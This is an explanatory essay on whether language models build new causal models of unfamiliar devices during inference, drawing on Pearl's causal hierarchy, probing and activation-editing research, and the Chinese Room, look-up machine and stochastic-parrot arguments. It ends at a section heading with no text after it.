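# Whether language models build new causal models of a task during inference

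## What it would mean to build a causal model while answering

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights then stay fixed while the model answers questions. People often ask about systems that no training text can have described, such as a codebase written last week, a game with house rules, or a machine invented for the question. The models often answer correctly, and researchers disagree about how. Some think the network works out how the unfamiliar system operates while answering, and uses that to produce its reply. Others think it reuses and recombines pieces of similar material from training and copies the rest from the prompt. Both accounts predict the same reply to most ordinary questions, so telling them apart requires being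 precise about what it means to work out how a system operates.

### What happens at inference

Inference means running a network after its training. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other positions to each vector, and a small sub-network transforms the result. The numbers computed for each token along the way are called activations. The model uses the last of them to calculate the probability of every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper for non-specialists, points out that each run yields one token and can use only the weights and the text so far. Anything the model builds while answering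 must therefore be in the activations or in the accumulating text.

If a prompt shows three words in a made-up cipher and the model deciphers a fourth, it has picked up a pattern without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for every token the model generates afterward.

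Experimenters have two main tools for looking inside a run. The first is a probe, a small classifier they train to read a given fact off the activations, which shows whether the network represents that fact. *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024) explains that a probe should be small because a powerful one might work the fact out by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. The second tool is the activation edit. Experimenters change some of the activations during a run and see whether the answer changes, which shows whether the network uses what they changed. In one common version, described in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they save the activations from one prompt and swap a chosen part of them into a run on a different prompt.

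### A device with three parts

Take a device that nobody has built. Pulling the dax turns the wug, and the wug lights the zib. A causal model of it describes the parts and which ones set which, so that one can work out what happens if somebody changes a part from outside. With 1 for "pulled", "turned" or "lit" and 0 for the opposite, two equations are enough:

Wug := Dax

Zib := Wug

The dax has no equation because its value comes from outside the device. *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019) explains that the sign := marks a direction. The wug takes its value from the dax, and the equation can't be reversed to make the dax depend on the wug.

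Suppose someone has logged a thousand runs of the device, and in every run the three parts are either all at 1 or all at 0. The log is enough to answer the question "someone pulled the dax; is the zib lit?", because the zib is lit in every run with a pulled dax. But it isn't enough to answer "if someone holds the wug still and pulls the dax, does the zib light?", because no run has a pulled dax and a still wug. Another million runs of the same kind wouldn't help, because other devices would have produced exactly the same log.

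| Wiring | Equations | The zib, when someone holds the wug still and pulls the dax |
|---|---|---|
| The dax turns the wug, the wug lights the zib | Wug := Dax; Zib := Wug | stays dark |
| The dax turns the wug and also lights the zib | Wug := Dax; Zib := Dax | lights |
| The dax lights the zib, the zib turns the wug | Zib := Dax; Wug := Zib | lights |

Holding the wug still is an intervention, written do(Wug = 0). To compute its effect, one replaces the equation for the wug with Wug := 0, leaves every other equation unchanged and solves again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) applies the same operation to a gas grill. With the gas on high, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone sets the flame to low by some outside means, the model predicts that the meat will be rare and the gas will still be on high, because changing the flame affects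 the meat but not the gas.

Seeing and setting also lead to different conclusions here. Someone who sees that the wug isn't moving can infer that nobody pulled the dax, but someone who holds it in place learns nothing about the dax. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. In the first sentence, the listener accepts new information about Oswald while still taking Kennedy's death as a fact. In the second, the listener imagines history rerun with one thing changed, and Kennedy may or may not die.

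A sentence of that kind is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in an observed case if one part of it had been different. Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the value Y would have had if X had been x, given background conditions u. He defines it as the solution for Y in the model M_x, the original model with the equation for X replaced by X = x.

An unreliable copy of the device shows why this can demand more than an intervention question does. Let the gear between dax and wug slip in one run out of ten, and let the zib's battery be flat, independently, in one run out of ten:

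Wug := Dax × Gear

Zib := Wug × Battery

On Wednesday someone pulled the dax and the zib stayed dark. Pearl's procedure takes three steps to work out whether the zib would have lit if someone had turned the wug by hand. Abduction uses the evidence to revise beliefs about the background conditions. Of every hundred runs with a pulled dax, 81 light the zib and 19 do not, and in 9 of those 19 the battery was charged but the gear slipped. Action replaces the equation for the wug with Wug := 1. Prediction then solves the altered model, in which the zib lights if the battery was charged, so the probability is 9 in 19, or about 47%. For a run that has not happened yet, turning the wug by hand would light the zib nine times in ten. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sorts questions by the steps they require: abduction and prediction for questions about observations, action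 and prediction for questions about interventions, and all three for counterfactuals.

The equations describe the device's structure, which is how its parts affect one another. Its state is the current condition of those parts, for instance dax pulled, wug turned, battery flat. The difference matters for interpreting experiments because a network can track a chess position (state) using rules it learned in training (structure), without building any new structure. Similarly, if a probe finds "the wug is turned" in the activations, that is evidence about state and doesn't show whether the network represents the device's structure.

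### Other ways to arrive at the right answer

A language model's correct answer that the zib stays dark when someone holds the wug is weak evidence that it built a causal model of the dax. Training text contains many descriptions of levers that drive wheels and wheels that close switches, and many remarks that a chain fails when one link does. A network could get the answer by matching the prompt to this stock pattern. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes two sceptical positions of this sort. One is that language models approximately retrieve memorised training data, and the other is that they have learned a very large number of brittle shortcuts. Her example of a shortcut comes from an older image classifier for skin lesions, which tended to classify a lesion as malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions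 in its training set.

The network can also copy the answer from the prompt. If the prompt describes several runs in which someone pulled the dax and the zib lit, the network can find an earlier mention of a pulled dax and repeat what came after it. Attention heads in induction circuits do this well. Copying gives the right answer to the ordinary question but the wrong one to the question about the held wug, unless the prompt includes a run with a held wug. Including such a run makes the test a poor one, because the network can copy that answer too.

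The network might also represent the device correctly but answer by some other route. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a network whose activations at some layer are divided into two parts. One part contains a faithful model of the world, but the rest of the network reads only the other part. A probe would find the model even though the answers don't depend on it. They add that this is a practical worry, because a network has so many activations that a simple read-out will often pick up some simple fact the network never uses. We can call a representation "used" if the answer depends on it and "inert" if it doesn't.

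### Five conditions

The full claim is that a language model builds a causal model of an unfamiliar system during inference. For this to be true, the network must use the context to build a model that is new, causal, and reusable for other questions about the same system, and the answer must depend on that model.

The causal model has to be new, because otherwise the network could be recalling one from training. Only the arrangement has to be new, and the parts themselves, such as levers, can be familiar. A test is therefore better evidence of newness when the parts could have been arranged in more ways. Three parts can be wired without loops in only 25 ways, the most familiar being a simple chain, while eight parts can be wired without loops in more than 780 billion ways. A correct answer about a randomly drawn device with eight parts is much harder to attribute to a memorised case. The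 network may still be applying a general method that it learned in training, but that is no objection, since a person can solve a new equation by an old method.

A log of past runs does not meet the causal condition. A network with a perfect compressed log would predict well only until somebody intervened by holding the wug.

Whether a model is built from the context is a separate question from whether it is new. A prompt that mentions a thermostat can lead a network to retrieve a model of thermostats already in its weights, in which case the context selects the model but doesn't supply its content. A network might also assume a chain whenever it reads about three parts, in whatever order they appear. Its chain of dax, wug and zib would be new, but it would match the description only by luck. One can test for this by changing one clause of the description, so that the dax rather than the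 wug lights the zib, and checking whether the answer about the held wug changes from dark to lit.

A representation meets the condition of use only if it affects the model's output, and the way to test this is to edit the model's activations. Li and colleagues give the example of an older network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made it write positive text. A similar experiment for the dax would transplant whatever encodes "the dax lights the zib" into a run on the original description. If the model uses this representation, its answer about the held wug should flip even though the prompt is unchanged.

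Unlike a one-off calculation, a model of the device can be reused to answer other questions. Someone who knows the wiring can also say which part to jam to keep the zib dark, or what a lit zib implies about the dax. Editing the wiring should change all of these answers together. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes a network that predicted well but lacked this property. It gave turn-by-turn driving directions in New York with near-perfect accuracy, but its performance collapsed when the researchers closed some streets and added detours. The street map they reconstructed from its behaviour contained many streets that do not exist. The case shows that a network can predict well without an accurate model, but because this one learned its routes in training, it is not evidence about what happens in context. MIT's *Can large language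 models figure out the real world?* illustrates the same distinction with breeders, who improved crops and animals for centuries before Mendel found the laws of inheritance, though only the laws carry over to new problems.

Reusability is probably the most debatable of the five conditions. Someone who works out one answer about the dax and then forgets the device has presumably still modelled it. The condition should require only that the same representation would have worked for another question while it lasted.

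### How this compares with "world model"

Most of the literature discusses this under the term "world model", which covers very different things. The first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says there is no standard method for deciding whether a language model has a world model, partly because definitions are vague and partly because it is hard for experimenters to separate shallow heuristics from internal representations of how an environment works.

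Li and colleagues offer the most exact definition. Let W be the world and α the process of observation that turns it into the network's input X. The network is split at some layer, so that f₁ maps the input to the activations Z and f₂ maps the activations to the output Y. The activations contain a world model M if there is a simple read-out g from Z to M, and a simple or humanly describable function φ from W to M, such that φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. Reading the activations then gives the same result as simplifying the world directly. The definition does not depend on behaviour, so on their account a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a look-up table has no model of the game.

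They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple read-out can get M directly from the input. This is stricter than it sounds, since a long enough series of readings of a single quantity can already contain the full state of the system that produced it. The dax example may fail this condition, because the prompt describes the wiring and a probe may just be detecting those words. A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple read-out can get M from the output. It is "causal" if M determines at least some aspect of the output.

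They call a world model causal if it has effects inside the network, the condition called use above. The model need not represent any causes. They say that they define only the representation of a state and leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network could meet all their criteria and still be unable to answer questions about the held wug. Their definition also doesn't require the model to be new, so it applies equally to one learned in training.

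In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) adapt this definition to the prompt. They define in-context world modelling as inferring a world from observations in the context and then performing a different task over it. They measure separately whether the network constructs a representation and whether its predictions depend on it. This comes close to the full claim but lacks the causal condition, because their worlds are static layouts and their definition excludes state transitions and causal dynamics.

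Andreas grades models by the questions they can answer and by how much work they leave to the user. A map of the solar system shows which planet is farther from the Sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, can also show when the next eclipse will happen, but its gears fix the orbits, so a user would have to take it apart to find out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places. A physical simulation can answer that question too, but it takes much more computation and setup. Mitchell's summary of the scheme puts a look-up table below the map. On this scale, the log of the dax is a look-up table and a sealed working copy of the device is an orrery. The equations are at the level of the simulation, because one can replace any of them without changing the rest. The full claim therefore requires the highest grade of model, though of a very small system. In August 2024, Andreas placed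 language models between map and orrery during ordinary text generation, and somewhat higher when they had tools or room to write out intermediate work.

*From task structures to world models* (2023) defines world models as structure-preserving causal abstractions of real things and processes. This definition includes causation, which Li and colleagues leave out. It also limits the term to models of the real world, where the dax does not exist.

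### Where such a model could sit

The causal model could be in the network's activations or, as Andreas's remark about written work suggests, in its reasoning text. If it is in the activations, researchers can reach it only with probes and edits, and the network has a fixed number of layers on each run to build and consult it. If the network instead writes "the wug lights the zib, so with the wug held the zib stays dark", it can read that piece of the causal structure on every later run, and an experimenter can edit it directly. But the network might have given the same answer whatever the steps contained, in which case the text played no part in producing it.

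The causal model could also be in an external program. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system in which a language model translates sentences into a probabilistic programming language and a separate engine does the inference. For the dax, the program would contain the two equations, and an intervention would mean changing one line. Such a program can clearly be new, causal and reusable, and the answer clearly depends on it. But because the network only writes the causal model and the engine runs it, success shows that the network can construct a causal model from a description, not whether it could have reasoned with one unaided.

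A language model that can operate the device gets better evidence than one that can only read about it, because it can hold the wug, pull the dax and see what happens. It still has to store its conclusions in its activations, its text or a program.

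## What the Chinese Room and stochastic-parrot arguments do and do not show

Two well-known arguments seem to settle in advance whether a language model could build a causal model of the dax device, but only the second addresses how a language model arrives at its answers, which is what matters for the dax. The first, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. The second, from 2021, describes language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of text from their training. People often treat them as one argument because both deny that the machine understands. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) lays out the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: anything that passes the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, can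 think; current language models pass it; and current language models are stochastic parrots, which don't think. Searle rejects the first claim, and the parrot argument supports the third.

### Searle's argument and the replies to it

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could answer that he didn't because it had a stored representation of what normally happens in restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that such a program literally understands the story. He doesn't object to "weak AI", the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

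His thought experiment puts a person in the place of the computer. A man who reads no Chinese sits in a locked room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. After enough practice his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument from there is short:

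1. If strong AI is right, whatever runs the right program for Chinese understands Chinese.
2. The man runs that program, because he carries out every step of it.
3. The man doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding, and a computer that runs it has nothing relevant that the man lacks.

Searle argues that a better program wouldn't understand the symbols either, because every program works on symbols by their form alone, and a person could always follow it without knowing what they mean. He later restated the argument as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms": programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form alone isn't enough for content.

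Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but hold that the whole system does, which includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that a second subsystem in his head understands Chinese. Searle objects that their only evidence for this is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute.

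According to the robot reply, the computer would understand if it controlled a body with a camera and limbs. Searle puts the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. The brain-simulator reply imagines a program that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Here Searle has the man open and close valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, he says, because the simulation copies only the pattern of the firing and leaves out the brain's causal power to produce mental states. (By "causal power" he means what brain tissue does. He isn't talking about descriptions of causes, such as the dax equations.)

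### A causal model on a sheet of paper

Suppose somebody passes a Chinese description of the dax device into the room, followed by the question about the held wug. The rules could require the man to copy certain symbols onto a blank sheet and draw an arrow from one to another whenever a second kind of symbol links them in the text. If the question contains the symbol for "holds", the rules could require him to erase every arrow that points to the held part, write 0 beside that part and then follow the remaining arrows. He would recognize the symbols only by their shapes, but the sheet would contain the wiring of the device, and erasing those arrows and writing 0 would be the operation do(Wug = 0).

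This sheet can meet all five conditions for the full claim. It is new if nobody has used that wiring before, it is causal, and its arrows come from the description. If someone redrew an arrow, the man's answers would change. He could also use the same sheet to work out which part to jam to keep the zib dark. Yet he would not know he was dealing with a machine, and Searle would still deny that he understood anything.

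Searle's argument doesn't rule out a causal model inside a language model, and finding one wouldn't refute him. Two of his own examples support this. Schank's program contained a representation of restaurants that its programmers had put there. A perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain would reproduce whatever that brain does when it works out how a machine operates. Searle denies that either one understands, but he doesn't claim that either lacks a model.

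The systems reply also looks better when the question is about causal models. Searle infers that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him does. That inference is debatable for understanding, but it clearly fails for many other properties. A man who has never learned chess could beat a strong player by following a chess program. The procedure he followed would contain the analysis of the game, even though he couldn't explain a single move. Similarly, the room can contain a model of the dax that the man knows nothing about.

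A follower of Searle could still object to the word "model". Searle holds that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who program and use it, and that even a stomach could be described as processing information if one were free to interpret its inputs and outputs at will. If the sheet is a model of the dax only because an onlooker reads it that way, then almost anything could be a model of the dax. This is a good objection to any definition that requires only some mapping between marks and parts. The conditions of use and reuse also require that changing one arrow alters the answers to several questions, and that each new answer matches how the rewired device would behave. A stomach does not meet these conditions under any interpretation, because it cannot answer questions about the wug. The experiments can leave open whether the marks also mean anything in Searle's sense.

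### Block's look-up machine

The rules in the room could also have handled the dax by simply listing the question and its answer. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that works only this way. A team of programmers writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, the credit would go to the programmer who had thought of it.

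Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, counts against its being intelligent. Even if Ben-Yami is right about intelligence, Block's example shows that two machines could give identical answers about every dax while only one had a model of it.

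Searle and Block are therefore making different points. Searle claims that no formal method is enough for understanding, and insists that he isn't just saying that machines can produce the same answers by different formal methods. Block thinks that whether a machine is intelligent depends on the method it uses. He allows that a machine with general methods for learning and problem solving would be intelligent in its own right, even though people had built it. Evidence about what happens inside a network therefore bears directly on Block's question and hardly at all on Searle's.

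A real language model is too small to be a table of this kind, with a separate entry for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, or about 10⁹⁴. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so there are more than 10⁸⁰ possible prompts for every bit.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, so a fairer count would include only the sensible ones. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of a hundred such sentences then gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities. Counting invented devices avoids this guesswork. Suppose each device has eight parts, named with different tokens from the 50,000 and wired in any of the 780 billion ways that contain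 no loop, and each part switches on when any part wired to it is on. This gives about 10⁴⁵ devices, more than any network could store, and each has a definite answer to every question about a held part.

None of this affects Block's argument, which is against a definition of intelligence and requires only a logically possible machine. But it does rule out the full table as an account of actual language models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) reach the same conclusion from experiments. They report that language models memorise some training passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and that they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

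The arithmetic doesn't exclude a compressed set of shortcuts. Block himself suggests a hybrid machine that combines a small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like the one in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA took about two hundred lines of code. It looked for keywords, so a few rules could cover an unlimited number of inputs. For example, a sentence containing "father" might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

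For the dax, the stock broken-chain pattern is a trick of this kind. It gives the right answer for every simple chain but fails when the dax also lights the zib directly. Someone could add a second trick that looks for other routes, then a third for parts that need two causes at once. If the tricks eventually gave the right answer for every wiring and every held part, they would compute the same thing as the equations. The remaining difference would be whether one stored record of the wiring is used for all the questions or each question has its own trick.

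Millière and Buckner describe the more sophisticated sceptic as someone who accepts that language models generalise, but only to cases close to their training examples, and who expects them to fail where training offers little support. Their survey cites supporting studies in which small changes to a familiar puzzle made performance collapse, including variations on the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Most of the studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

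### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use another thought experiment to make their case about language models. Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph through an undersea cable, and a hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, until it can imitate one of the speakers in small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus can't respond properly, because it has never connected any of the words to the things they stand for.

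Like the dax, the catapult is a new device that the octopus knows only from a description. The example combines a claim about meaning with a prediction about behaviour, and one could be true without the other. The octopus may have no idea what rope or wood is, but it could still work out from the message that the rope holds the arm and the arm throws the load, so a jammed arm would throw nothing. Bender and Koller's general thesis is that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. Even if that is correct, the system may still be able to work out which named part affects which.

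Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accept that the octopus carries information about the catapult, because it can predict what people will say about it. But they think the story leaves open whether anything inside the octopus represents the catapult and affects those predictions. They add that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists infer microscopic things they can't see. They concede that there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses of this sort.

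Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested GPT-3, which had learned only from text. The prompts contained grids of zeros with a single 1, along with labels for its direction. After examples of only northerly and easterly positions, GPT-3 could label southerly and westerly ones. It could also do this when the experimenters rotated the whole scheme, so that the labels no longer matched ordinary usage. This counts against the idea that words learned from text can never be linked to anything else. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 built a new model, because training text commonly describes how the four directions relate to one another. The prompt only had to show how that arrangement fitted the grid.

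The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about the risks of ever larger language models, such as biased and undocumented training data. Its famous passage argues that people mistake the output for meaningful text because they automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions, which makes the text seem coherent. According to the paper, there is no such intent behind a language model's text, nor "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. It concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning".

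### Meaning, mechanism and novelty

That passage makes several claims, and they need different evidence. The claim about meaning depends on what gives words their meaning, which philosophers dispute. Millière and Buckner describe one tradition, after Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, in which a word refers to a thing through a chain of use that goes back to the original naming. A language model's words might then inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text. In another tradition, a word's meaning is its place in a network of inferences, which a model might be able to learn from text alone. No experiment on a language model will decide between these theories. The dispute matters less for the word "dax", because the dax doesn't exist and even for a human reader the word means only what the description says.

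The stochastic-parrot argument claims that a language model produces text by combining sequences it has seen, without a model of the world. Researchers can test this claim about mechanism with probes and activation edits. Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on lists of Othello moves, is a counterexample to the general form of the claim, because it represents the state of the board internally and its moves depend on that representation.

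The paper's reason for the claim is also weaker than the claim itself. If the training data contained no thoughts shared with a listener, that might show that a language model has no communicative intent, but it leaves open what the network computes in order to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". It takes the task that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. (Pearl's argument that observations alone can't settle causes, which the philosopher Justin Tiehen applies to language models, is a separate and more specific one.)

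The claim that a model's output consists of pieces from training is the easiest to test but also the easiest to misread. Researchers can search the training data for a model's sentences, and they find that many aren't there. A defender of the parrot argument can reply that a new sentence may still be a new combination of old pieces, as nearly every human sentence is. The right answer about the dax, "the zib stays dark", consists of familiar words and a nonsense word from the prompt, so whether the wording is new is irrelevant here. The relevant test is to change the wiring and check whether the model's choice between "stays dark" and "lights" changes accordingly.

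Bender has since made the claims about mechanism and meaning separately. In Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), an interview from the month before the paper's conference, she described the technology as pattern recognition. She said the patterns come from the training data and the system reproduces them when people use it. This claim about mechanism can't be a complete account, because a language model can also follow patterns that only the prompt contains, as with the made-up cipher. Some of these cases may be simple copying, however, so they don't show that the model builds anything causal. In slides for a later talk about medicine, Bender returned to meaning, writing that one can't learn it from form alone and that it is easy to imagine language models have understood when they haven't.

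### What the replies establish

The first of Goldstein and Levinstein's four replies to the parrot argument is that it proves too much, because human thought also involves a great deal of statistical learning. Rapaport similarly argues that if language models "really" only stitch word sequences together, then by the same standard human brains only fire neurons, and almost everyone agrees that the firing of neurons produces meaning. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a low-level description is enough to rule out meaning, but it doesn't show that anything more interesting happens at a higher level in a language model.

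Their second reply is that representing the world could be a good way to predict the next word. For instance, some grasp of physics would help a network continue a physics textbook. This explains why training might produce models of the world, but it doesn't show that it does. Their third reply is that language models have abilities nobody trained for directly, such as picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. But both sides are trying to explain this in-context learning, so it can't be evidence for either until someone has found out how it works.

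The fourth reply is the strongest because it draws on experiments that look inside the networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first it got every training example right but did badly on other sums, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data it had learned a general method, and it then shed the memorised answers. Researchers call this sudden change "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz (2025) note in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the network usually becomes simpler inside as it begins to generalise. Training on a prediction task can therefore produce a compact rule as well as a memorised list. The rule forms as the weights change, though, so grokking doesn't show that a network can build a model after its training has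 ended.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may be present but extremely complex and dependent on context. That may be so, but it makes the view hard to refute, because a model whose representations changed with every context would behave much like one that used only narrow rules.

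Beckmann and Queloz usefully shift the question from whether language models as a class understand to which mechanism handles a given task. They reject the idea that language models are real-life versions of Block's machine, but accept that the models memorise text, count word sequences and use shallow shortcuts. A single network can do all of this and also contain more general mechanisms. They distinguish forming concepts, tracking facts about the world, and finding a compact principle that connects many facts. When asked about the dax, a network could therefore use a causal model for one wording of the question and a stock phrase about broken chains for another.

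Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has a pattern of activations that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When researchers held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the network uses the representation, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network handles only word sequences. But the bridge is a familiar object mentioned many times in the training text, so the example doesn't show whether the network can build a representation of something new.

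The parrot passage's warning about readers is better supported. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use "linguistic pareidolia" to mean the tendency to see a mind in text that resembles human speech, as people see faces in clouds. They point out that better performance could strengthen this impression without justifying it. A fluent explanation of why the zib stays dark is therefore no better evidence of a causal model than a one-word answer, unless someone shows that the answer depends on what the explanation describes.

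### New mathematics as evidence

Two mathematical results from 2026 challenge the novelty claim much more strongly than a search for new sentences does. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026).

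By July the AI model Fable had helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point in a space to another point. A map's determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

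Neither model can have recited its result from training, because nobody had the result before. Block's explanation of his machine doesn't fit either, since no programmer had thought of the counterexample and stored it. The word "haphazardly" doesn't fit because a proof fails if one essential step is wrong, and a random polynomial map will almost never have the required determinant. Whatever these models were doing, their choices must have followed the mathematics closely.

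The results don't show how the models did it, because several methods could have produced the same short list of polynomials. The models may have combined known constructions in an order nobody had tried, writing out and discarding many attempts along the way. They could have used programs to check candidates. They could also have formed a representation of the problem in their activations and reasoned with that, or done some of each. Tao's remark makes a blind search implausible, but not a search narrowed by good guesses, and those guesses could have come from patterns in published mathematics.

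Searle could accept both results without changing his mind, because the man in the room could also produce the counterexample by following rules. The results also don't test the causal condition. A polynomial map has no parts that someone could fix from outside while the rest kept running, so a model of one doesn't have to distinguish observing a value from setting it.

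## How training on text could teach a model to work out unfamiliar causes

Pearl's work on causation provides an argument that no amount of reading could teach a language model to work out how an unfamiliar device responds when someone interferes with it. This argument is about what a learner can find out from its data, unlike Searle's, and it rests on a theorem, unlike the stochastic-parrot claim.

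### Pearl's three levels

Pearl arranges questions about a system in three levels: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. He writes them P(y | x), P(y | do(x)) and P(yₓ | x′, y′), where x′ and y′ are the values that X and Y actually took. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the levels with examples from medicine. A symptom suggests a disease, taking an aspirin may cure a headache, and someone whose headache has gone may wonder whether the aspirin stopped it.

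An example with two lamps, A and B, shows why the first level doesn't determine the second. Each lamp is lit half the time, and they are in the same state 90% of the time. Lamp A may control lamp B, which copies it nine times out of ten. Lamp B may instead control lamp A. Or a hidden current may control both, with A always following the current and B following it nine times out of ten.

| Wiring | The lamps agree when nobody touches them | The second lights when someone switches on the first | The first lights when someone switches on the second |
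|---|---|---|---|
| The first lamp drives the second | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| A hidden current drives both | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| The second lamp drives the first | 90% | 50% | 90% |

Someone who only watches will see both lamps lit 45% of the time, both dark 45% of the time and just one lit 10% of the time, whichever wiring is real. As with the log of the dax device, a longer record wouldn't help them work out which it is.

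Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. For any causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables depend on each other at all, there is always a rival model in which a single hidden cause produces every observed pattern, as the current does with the lamps. Similarly, experiments almost never settle every counterfactual. The full result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, is that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one in which a lower level settles a higher level. Answering questions at one level therefore takes knowledge from that level or a higher one. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar result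 by another route, showing that causal inference without assumptions can succeed only in a "meager" (technically, negligible) set of models.

The gaps between levels can be large. Suppose two independent coin tosses decide who takes a drug and who recovers, so the drug has no effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second case with the same patient records, in which giving everyone the drug would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters. In a third case, the drug saves half the patients and kills the other half. Every patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it, but even a randomised trial would find no effect because it measures only the average.

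### The argument against language models

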